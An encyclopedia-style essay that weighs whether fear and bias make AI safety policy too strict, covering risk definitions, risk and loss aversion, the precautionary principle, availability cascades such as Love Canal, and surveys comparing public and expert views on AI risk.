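# Risk Aversion, Bias and Quantitative Criteria in AI Safety Policy

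## Risk, risk aversion and mistaken fear

AI safety policy covers the laws, standards and company commitments that governments and developers use to try to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Some critics argue that people fear AI more than the evidence warrants, that this fear makes policy too strict, and that numerical criteria should replace human judgement of the danger. Others reply that caution about irreversible harm is reasonable, and that every measure of risk involves value choices and is least reliable for rare disasters.

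At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance objected that conferences on new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. The rational position, according to Lind (2026) in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, is that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compared the current warning of a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade with older alarms, such as the forecast after the First World War that the next war would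 wipe out European civilisation.

These complaints differ, because calling people risk-averse describes what they want, while calling them panicked alleges that they have the facts wrong. Either could be true of someone who supports a strict rule, and the rule would be the same in both cases.

### What risk is

Most engineers start from the definition of risk given by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two risk analysts who worked on nuclear power. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table in which each line gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk of an activity is the set of all these triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*).

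A hazard is a source of danger, while the risk it poses also depends on the circumstances. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the crossing is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in the *Queen Elizabeth*. By this definition, an AI model that could help someone make a weapon is a hazard, and the size of the risk also depends on who can access it and what safeguards are in place.

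It is tempting to boil the table down to one figure. Multiply each probability by its damage, add up the products, and the result is the expected loss:

expected loss = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

Many engineers call this expected loss the risk, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives it as an often-used definition, with units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading. An activity that kills one person every year has an expected loss of one death a year, and so does an activity with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people. Hardly anyone would regard the two as the same risk, and a regulator would handle them differently. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept" and preferred a curve that shows the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. The expected loss is the mean of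 that curve and does not describe its shape.

### Two people refuse the same bet

Suppose Anna has 100 and someone offers her a bet on a fair coin. She ends up with 150 if it lands heads and 60 if it lands tails. She refuses, even though the average outcome is 105, which is more than she has.

Economists explain such a refusal with a utility function, a curve that gives each outcome a number for how much it is worth to the person. In expected utility theory, people choose the option with the highest average utility, which need not be the option with the highest average amount of money. If the curve is concave, it flattens as it rises, so each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Let Anna's utility be the natural logarithm of what she owns. Then 100 is worth 4.61 to her, 150 is worth 5.01 and 60 is worth 4.09. Winning 50 would add about 0.41, and losing 40 would take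 away about 0.51. The bet's average utility is 4.55, less than the 4.61 she keeps if she refuses, and she would even rather have 95 for certain than take the bet.

Anna's choice is an example of risk aversion, which means preferring a safer option to a riskier one whose average result is the same or somewhat better. She isn't making a mistake, because she knows the coin is fair and can work out the average. She would take the same bet if she owned more than 200, and with only 100 she would take it if the stakes were less than half as large. She becomes more cautious as the share of her wealth at risk grows.

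Ben also has 100 and also refuses, but he values each unit of money equally, so he is neutral to risk and judges the bet only by its average. He refuses because he overestimates the chance of tails, putting it at 70 percent. That would make the bet worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 150 = 87, less than the 100 he keeps. The true average is 105, so by his own standard he should have accepted, and by refusing he gives up an average gain of 5.

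If Ben habitually overestimates the chance of losing, he has a bias, which is a systematic error in judging how likely or how severe something is. Bias differs from ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked beforehand whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said no, which was a reasonable answer given what he knew. Ben, by contrast, has the evidence but misreads it. The size of the error also matters. If Ben had put the chance of tails at 55 percent, he would still have been wrong, but he would have calculated an average of 100.5 and taken the bet.

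Anyone who sees only the two refusals cannot tell Anna from Ben. A record of a thousand tosses would distinguish them, because Ben should change his mind after reading it but Anna has no reason to. No such record exists for the AI disasters that people argue about most, which is one reason why accusations of bias are easy to make and hard to settle.

The textbook account explains risk aversion by a concave utility curve, but philosophers dispute whether this explanation is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants a very large prize before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory can only represent both with the same concave curve, although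 only the first drinker values coffee that way.

A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin makes the difficulty worse. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, no matter how rich they were. If the reason is a concave utility curve, that person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars. Few people would do that, so much of everyday caution about small stakes must have another cause.

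### Losses and unknown odds

One candidate is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Losses and gains are measured from a reference point, usually what the person has now. With a loss aversion coefficient of 2, losing 10 hurts as much as winning 20 pleases. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Earlier estimates vary more widely. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares that mean with the 2.25 that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1992 and with the 1.31 from a review of 17 studies of money lotteries.

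Any of these values is high enough to make a person refuse the bet on the coin. A person who feels losses 1.955 times as strongly as gains values it at half of 50 minus half of 78.2, or about −14, and the break-even coefficient is just 1.25. But the same bet can be described with 60 as the starting point, as a choice between 40 more for certain and an even chance of 90 more or nothing more. This description contains no losses, so the same person compares the average gain of 45 with the certain 40 and accepts, even though the possible final sums have not changed. Anna would refuse under both descriptions, since she considers only the final sums. This dependence on the description makes loss aversion harder to defend than risk aversion, although the loss-averse person need not have misjudged any probability.

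Anyone could check the odds of Anna and Ben's coin. Decision theorists distinguish such cases from those in which nobody can put a precise probability on the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a further case, "ignorance", in which people cannot even list the outcomes. Writers in this tradition often use "risk" only for known probabilities, which is narrower than Kaplan and Garrick's use. Economists usually deal with missing probabilities by letting people supply their own and then calculating as before, an approach Stefánsson reviews in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*.

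People do not behave that way, as Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 with an example of an urn holding 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

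Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer D to C. Yet A is better than B only if red is more likely than black, and D is better than C only if black is more likely than red, because C and D pay the same on yellow. No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices. A and D both have known odds, one in three for A and two in three for D. Preferring known probabilities to unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. One rule that reproduces this preference values each bet at its lowest average payoff across all possible mixtures of balls, which gives about $33 for A, nothing for B, $33 for C and $67 for D.

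Whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites philosophers who see no good practical reason for it, but also gives an example in its favor. A woman can bet on a tennis match between two players she knows to be evenly matched, or on one between two players she knows nothing about. She should give each player an even chance in both matches, yet it seems sensible for her to bet only on the first match.

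In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) separate chance variation, which study cannot remove, from lack of knowledge, which study can reduce. They suggest expressing lack of knowledge as a range. For example, an assessor might put the chance that a model gives inaccurate information between 25 and 50 percent instead of at 40 percent.

Something like ambiguity aversion may influence public opinion on AI. In the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents who found AI's consequences unpredictable preferred safety over innovation more strongly than those who found them predictable. This does not prove that ambiguity aversion is the cause, because people who call a technology unpredictable may also expect more harm from it, which could explain their preference without any dislike of unknown odds.

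### The official who gets the blame

Clara looks after 100 for a client. She judges the coin correctly, and neither she nor the client minds risk. But she will lose her job if the client ends with 60, and will get only a word of thanks if the client ends with 150. Nobody will ask about the bet if she turns it down, so she has good reason to do that, and she does.

Public officials can find themselves in Clara's position. If an official approves a product that injures people, the victims can be identified, and newspapers and legislators will ask who approved it. If the official blocks a product that would have helped more people than it hurt, the people it would have helped usually never find out. Suppose a product would save 100 lives and cause 20 deaths. An official who would be held accountable for all 20 deaths after approving it, but for only a tenth of the 100 after blocking it, will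 weigh 20 against 10 and block it.

Caution can therefore exceed what the averages support for three reasons: a preference for safety, a mistaken estimate, or a lopsided system of blame. Better evidence should make Ben less cautious, but not Clara, whose estimate is already right and who would need different incentives. Anna's caution needs no correction when the money is her own, but if she were choosing for millions of people, she would owe them a reason for imposing her preference on them. Incentives can also encourage too little caution, as when a company director profits from a launch while strangers bear the harm, or when a minister's reputation depends on growth.

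### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Much of the dispute over how strict regulation should be goes back to the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm justifies protective action before the harm is proven. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experience with substances such as asbestos, whose link to lung disease was often proven too late to prevent severe damage, partly motivated the principle.

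The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference produced in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government may still conclude that a measure costs too much or that the threat is not serious.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in 1998 and agreed on a strong form of the precautionary principle. It holds that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures *should* be taken even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles* describes a strong version that goes further and ignores the cost of prevention. The Wingspread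 wording does not go that far, since it calls for examining every alternative, including doing nothing. Critics say that strong versions paralyse decisions, while defenders say that some losses are bad enough to justify them. Objections to the strong form alone do not apply to the Rio version.

The Wingspread group also objected to risk assessment as a method. In the preamble to IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, the group declared that existing regulations, "particularly those based on risk assessment", had failed to protect people and nature adequately. It thought calculation had made policy too lax. The critics who want numerical criteria for AI also expect calculation to loosen policy, but they would consider that an improvement.

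### Two questions that come apart

Whether AI policy is too strict depends on how the current rules compare with what they ought to be, so evidence of bias alone cannot settle it. People can overestimate a danger and still live under rules that are too weak for it, if their fear never influenced legislators. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and not even then if the same benefits are available more safely. A safety rule also has to be judged against its alternatives. To show that it is too strict, a critic has to compare the harms each option would prevent and the burdens each would impose.

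Whether to base decisions on numbers is a question about method. Paté-Cornell, an engineer who works on risk analysis, contrasts qualitative assessments, which end in adjectives such as "small", with quantitative ones, which compute the probability and consequences of each failure. A quantitative criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties the decision to the computed number. The rule can be strict or lenient. Someone who thinks AI policy is dangerously weak may want hard numerical limits, while Lind, who thinks the alarm is overdone, would rely mainly on ordinary law and asks for no new number.

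A formula does not by itself correct a mistake. If Ben applies the rule "accept if the average exceeds 100" with his mistaken figure of 70 percent, he will still refuse, now with a calculation to support him. If Anna applies the same rule with the correct odds, she will have to accept, even though her preference for refusing was not a mistake.

In AI policy, the data needed to quantify a risk may also be missing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits that would apply across the leading AI companies. It judges misuse, in which an AI system helps a person do damage, by expected harm. The method is to estimate the harm that would occur without AI and then the harm that AI adds. For biological weapons, there was too little evidence to support a quantitative limit.

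## The argument that fear makes regulation too strict

Critics who blame fear for strict AI policy rely on four premises, though few of them spell out all four:

1. People overrate frightening risks.
2. AI is one of those risks.
3. The error reaches policy, because officials share it or answer to voters who do.
4. Policy is therefore stricter than an accurate assessment of the risk would support.

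The policy analysts Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer gave an unusually full version of this argument in 2018, in Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*. They wrote that people can easily imagine the horrors a new technology might bring, but less easily its best outcomes. They argued that this makes the precautionary principle attractive, and that policymakers who follow it give up benefits nobody had pictured. O'Sullivan and Thierer preferred "permissionless innovation", under which developers go ahead mostly unhampered and the state steps in after harm has occurred, through product liability, consumer protection and similar law. They allowed limited rules for hard cases such as "killer robots". Their examples reflect the AI of 2018, including software that sorts restaurant photos, aids to medical diagnosis and driverless cars, and they described self-directing AI as still far away.

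They summed up the human failing as "We, as a species, are risk averse". But they describe a lopsided imagination that distorts people's sense of what is likely, which is Ben's problem with the coin rather than Anna's. Vance's complaint in Paris is ambiguous in the same way. In his remark about risk aversion, as transcribed in The Spectator's *Read*, he does not say whether the delegates have misjudged the danger or merely dislike it more than he does. He qualified his complaint by saying that safety concerns do not all "go out the window" but that opportunity should come first, as reproduced in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025).

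The argument resurfaced in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. Marc Hyden, in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, compared such warnings to the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012, and recommended that companies regulate themselves. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called most of the doom scenarios preposterous. Lind objected to both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new law, arguing that they treat AI as one technology when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence. This objection does not depend on whether people fear AI.

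Some of these writers speak of a "technopanic", which *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies. A technopanic in this sense can be justified, so the label does not show that anyone has made a mistake.

Whether people overrate the risk from AI in particular has to be judged from surveys and forecasts. The more general claims, that people overrate frightening risks and that their errors affect the law, are much older than the AI debate, and there is a good deal of evidence about both.

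### When examples stand in for odds

Most people don't know the odds of an earthquake or a plane crash, so they often judge them by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic. Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, describes a demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, who showed people a list of well-known men and women and asked which sex had more names on it. People picked whichever sex had the more famous names.

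In another experiment that Sunstein reports, students read about an invented illness, Hyposcenia-B, that was supposedly spreading on their campus. One group read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as muscle aches and severe headaches. The other read about an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Everyone then imagined three weeks with the illness and described the experience in writing. The students with the easily imagined symptoms thought they were much more likely to catch it than the other group did.

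The shortcut usually works tolerably well, because past events are often the best guide to future ones. It also leads people to neglect risks as readily as to fear them. People buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades, and people on flood plains who have seen no recent flood are far less likely to insure. Sunstein expects people to neglect climate change in the same way, because nobody has yet seen its worst harms.

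He also cites George Loewenstein and Jane Mather, who found that public concern in the United States usually rises and falls with the actual risk. The exceptions were panics, such as those over herpes and teenage suicide in the 1970s and 1980s, when concern rose sharply although the problem had not grown. This is a considerable concession from a writer who thinks fear distorts policy, because it means that anyone who alleges a panic has to show that it is one of the exceptions.

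### When the odds stop mattering

The availability heuristic leads people to misjudge how likely an outcome is. In probability neglect, they react to how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to its probability.

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants imagined that they were due to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and said how much they would pay to get out of it. For some the bad outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payments were:

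| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the chance from 1 percent to 99 percent increased the payment 18-fold for the cash penalty, but by less than half for the shock. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of it should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered $7. Difficulty with percentages can't fully explain this, because the people facing the cash penalty were given the same percentages. However, the payments were hypothetical, and some of the $7 may have been for relief from waiting for the shock, since that worry is a real harm whatever the odds.

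Sunstein's own experiment used a more realistic question. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. They were in four groups, which differed in the size of the risk and in whether the question described the cancer plainly or as gruesome and intensely painful. The mean answers were:

| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Gruesome description |
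|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 |

Expected utility theory predicts that payments will rise about tenfold from the upper row to the lower. They rose by 173 percent with the plain description and by 81 percent with the gruesome one. Students who read the plain description valued each cancer case avoided inconsistently, at about $71 million when the risk was small and about $19 million when it was larger.

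The experiment is weaker evidence about fear. The gap between 173 and 81 percent was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about twenty students in each group. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an arsenic experiment with the same tenfold difference in risk and reports that willingness to pay "did not vary" when the cancer was described vividly. In the 2002 figures, the median did stay at $100, but the mean nearly doubled.

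People are insensitive to small probabilities even when nothing frightening is at stake. In a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Once a risk falls below some threshold, many treat it as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt, though over 40,000 trips the chance is about 1 in 100. So a person who neglects probability may demand far too much protection or refuse an easy and sensible precaution, depending on whether the danger has caught their attention.

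### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years studying which dangers catch people's attention, and summarised the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether scientists understand the danger. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds such groupings, to reduce 18 qualities, rated across 81 hazards, to two main factors.

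A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, deadly, able to kill many people at once, and unfair in who bears the harm. It scores high on the unknown factor if it is new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread mattered most for policy, because the higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation. When Slovic's group asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth.

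Slovic found that lay people gave fairly reasonable estimates when he asked them for the number of deaths in an average year. They ranked nuclear power first because they also considered other things, above all what could happen in a very bad year. The experts' rankings followed average annual deaths, so the gap need not be an error by the public. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to summing up a risk in one number applies to the experts here at least as much as to the public.

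Sunstein accepts that people care about painful deaths and unfair burdens, but he doubts that these values explain most of their disagreement with experts. He cites experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which made people indignant, with naturally occurring radon gas, which did not. Even when the stated risk was identical, people found the waste much more threatening. The indignation had nearly as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. A factor of 4,000 is hard to defend as a considered judgement, even if people may reasonably object more to a danger that a company imposes on them than to a natural one. The participants were also reporting how threatened they felt, not how wronged they felt.

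### The roads after 11 September 2001

People's answers to hypothetical questions may be a poor guide to what they do when mistakes have serious consequences. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studied American road traffic after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many people stopped flying. Driving is much more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he compared the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years and estimated about 350 additional road deaths, more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. In a later paper, he estimated about 1,500 additional deaths over twelve months.

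Su, Tran and colleagues disputed the explanation in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009). They found no lasting nationwide increase in driving or fatal crashes beyond the existing trend, but they did find more impaired driving and more road deaths in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and attributed both to stress. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded in *9/11, Act II* (2012) by comparing regions. They found that deaths had risen most where driving had risen most. The increase in driving depended partly on distance from New York but more on how many highways and cars an area had. This supports the original explanation, but the figure of 1,500 is still an estimate that depends on how many deaths one expects in a year without attacks.

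If Gigerenzer is right, hundreds of people died because travellers avoided a dreaded risk. It is less clear whether those travellers were biased. In October 2001 nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow, and someone who overestimated that danger may have been as reasonable as the man in Los Angeles who put his hand in his mailbox. The travellers were also making private decisions, whereas public fear can make regulation too strict only if it influences the government.

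### How a scare becomes a law

The best-known account of how fear shapes regulation is Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In their account, the process begins with an event that makes a danger easy to picture. People who know little about the danger take their neighbours' alarm as evidence and become alarmed too, which is an informational cascade. Others have doubts but stay quiet to avoid looking callous, which is a reputational cascade. Both cascades increase public discussion of the danger, so examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems even more likely. Activists, companies or politicians who understand the process can start it deliberately. The people involved need not be foolish, since it often makes sense to learn from others and to protect one's reputation.

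Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, covered it with earth and sold the land to the school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were then built on the site. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers reported black sludge and children with burns. In early 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but did not consider them threatening.

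That summer a resident, Lois Gibbs, read the newspaper stories and began going door to door with a petition. The health department gave residents test results without explaining what the numbers meant, so people relied on one another to interpret them. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. The other residents naturally wanted to know why they were supposed to be safe.

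By then it had become risky to disagree. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense after residents shouted at him that he was killing their children. People who questioned the alarm were accused of helping with a cover-up. In 1980 somebody leaked a study that the EPA had not yet reviewed. It reported abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents took two EPA officials hostage in May, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion for cleaning up waste sites, and by 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion.

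Reviewers later discredited the chromosome study. Kuran and Sunstein cite follow-up work by the state health department that found no abnormal health trends among the residents. They also point out that smoking, which was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, got far less attention from the government.

The story shows convincingly how fear can reach a legislature, but not how often it does. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that they picked cases that illustrate their theory well, and they did not count the scares that came to nothing. The EPA was also working on a waste law before Love Canal made the news, so fear may have hastened and enlarged the law without being its only cause. Cascades also don't always lead to stricter rules. In one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, companies publicise enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. They write that such campaigns often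 do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and that better safeguards need not mean more regulation or less.

Another of their cases is the crash of TWA flight 800, which killed 230 people in 1996. Rumours of terrorism led to new airport security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, although no evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the measures might save no lives and might even cause deaths by pushing travellers onto the roads. Five years after the crash, terrorists hijacked four airliners. The hijackings show how hard it is to call a precaution excessive when the danger is rare and the record is short. They don't prove that the measures were worth the money, since the measures failed to prevent the attacks.

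### The last ten percent

Regulators can also become too strict even when the public is not afraid. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, described how an agency with a single mission may pursue it well past the point where the benefits justify the cost. He called this tunnel vision, or the problem of "the last 10 percent".

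Suppose that removing nine tenths of the pollution at a site costs $1 million and prevents nine cases of cancer, and that removing the rest costs $9 million and prevents one more. That $9 million might have prevented nine cases at another site. The average cost can obscure this, because the whole job prevents ten cases for $10 million, and $1 million per case may look like a fair price.

Breyer had heard a real dispute of this kind, in which a company in New Hampshire fought an order to spend about $9 million on the final stage of cleaning up a waste dump. The site was a swamp, so no children played there. It was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm, and burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days.

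Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which public alarm, Congress's reactions and the uncertainties of technical risk assessment reinforce one another. He also complained that agencies choose their targets almost at random and value a life saved very differently from one programme to the next. His remedy was a small group of experienced civil servants with authority to set priorities across agencies. He objected to waste as much as to strictness, because an agency that spends $9 million cleaning up a swamp has less time and money for worse dangers. Calming the public would not necessarily relax a rule that is excessive because of an agency's tunnel vision.

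### A principle that forbids everything

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) uses these findings to argue against the precautionary principle. The precautions that the principle's strong form requires may themselves cause serious harm, and so may doing nothing. The principle therefore forbids every option, or as Sunstein puts it, "condemns the very steps that it requires".

In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a pesticide used on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA first put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people at all, though some scientists still defended the warning. A strong precautionary principle would have forbidden spraying Alar. But it would also have forbidden banning it because, as Kuran and Sunstein observe, growers would switch to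 substitutes that might be worse, and more expensive apples could lead children to eat less fruit. If Hyden is right that a ban on advanced AI would delay new medicines and give China the lead, the principle gives no clearer advice about pausing AI development.

Many people nevertheless find that the precautionary principle gives clear guidance. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that this is because they notice vivid risks and overlook others. Loss aversion makes them weigh a loss from the present state more heavily than a missed improvement, and a belief that nature is benevolent makes them more suspicious of artificial things. They also overlook the new risks that interfering with a system can create. Whole countries are selective in this way too. When he was writing, Europeans took precautions against climate change and genetically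 modified food, while Americans took them against hazardous waste dumps and terrorism, and Sunstein thought it made no sense to call either side more cautious in general.

The charge is sound against a rule that gives equal force to every conceivable serious harm, but it leaves the weaker Rio version untouched.

Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, found a gap in the argument even against the strong form of the principle. If bias makes people overlook some possible harms, they will overlook them when applying the principle too, and so will still reach a decision. Sunstein therefore can't say both that the principle paralyses people and that their biases keep them from noticing the harms that would paralyse them. Biased people will also do cost-benefit analysis badly, because they will leave out the same harms. To show that cost-benefit analysis is better, Sunstein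 would have to compare the policies that biased people arrive at by each method. Clarke found no such comparison in *Laws of Fear*.

This reply is narrower than it may seem. A principle that works only because its users miss half the consequences is a poor guide, and Clarke himself thought that a slower argument against it, with evidence on whether people can correct their biases, was promising. The case for cost-benefit analysis would then depend on how well it makes people look for the harms they had missed, which researchers could test.

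### Errors or values

In *Fear of Democracy*, a long review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) went further, arguing that much of what Sunstein calls bias expresses people's values. In a national survey of about 1,800 Americans, they found that beliefs about risk followed cultural outlook. People who favoured equality and collective responsibility worried more about nuclear power and pollution than people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. On guns, the first group feared shootings, while the second feared being unable to defend themselves. If a dispute about risk is partly a dispute about how to live, then handing it to insulated experts, as Sunstein proposed, means settling a political question as if it were a technical one.

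The survey is good evidence that attitudes to risk are tied to values, but it doesn't show that the resulting beliefs are correct. Someone may dislike nuclear power because it concentrates authority in large organisations, and officials should hear that preference. If the dislike also leads that person to overestimate the chance of a meltdown, their values don't make the estimate correct. Sunstein made much the same point in *Misfearing* (2006), his reply to the review.

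Bias can therefore also lead people to underestimate risks. If people who admire industry tend to play down industrial dangers, some of those who dismiss the risks of AI may be making the mistake they see in others. Neither side can work out whose probability estimates are right by examining the other's motives.

### What survives the objections

The evidence for probability neglect is strong. People respond much too weakly to differences between small probabilities, and a vivid or infuriating danger can alarm them almost regardless of how likely it is. Love Canal makes it plausible that governments sometimes act on this alarm. Critics of AI policy can therefore reasonably ask whether public fear led to a particular rule.

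The argument fails in its broadest form, which holds that human psychology by itself pushes regulation towards strictness. The same habits of mind also lead people to neglect risks, as when they live on flood plains without insurance or drive without seat belts. People tend to fear a danger too much if it resembles a recent disaster and too little if it has no precedent. They could do either with AI catastrophe, since films have made it easy to picture but nobody has lived through one. Even if the public were shown to overestimate the risk, regulation might not be too strict, because industry lobbying or hope of economic growth may push the law the other way. Hyden himself thought the bill he feared most, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, was unlikely to pass.

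Sunstein limited his theory to cases where someone can assign a probability to the risk. Where nobody can, he wrote in *Probability Neglect*, people might do well to concentrate on the worst case.

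## Whether AI risk is overrated and AI policy too strict

Most of the evidence that fear distorts judgement, and sometimes law, comes from dangers with a historical record, such as toxic waste and terrorism. A critic who extends the argument to AI has to show that people overrate the danger from AI and that the rules are stricter than the actual danger warrants. Nobody knows how great that danger is, so researchers have mostly compared the public's opinions with those of people who work on AI.

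### The public and the experts

The largest such comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work for AI conferences. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Seventeen percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of the experts.

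Public opinion has hardly changed since. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. Forty percent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected a positive effect (Good Faith Media, *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*, 2026). About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly.

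None of these questions is about how likely a particular harm is. Concern about AI in daily life can include worry about jobs, privacy or loneliness, and the gap between the public and the experts in the 2024 survey depended on the subject. Fifty-six percent of the public worried a great deal about losing jobs to AI, compared with 25 percent of the experts. The share was slightly higher among experts for inaccurate information (70 percent against 66) and the same in both groups for biased decisions (55 percent).

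The Forecasting Research Institute does ask for probabilities in its regular surveys of a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. An earlier round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covered the pace of progress and its overall effect. Both rounds took place between April and June 2026.

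| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when AI reliably does software tasks that take a human expert eight hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

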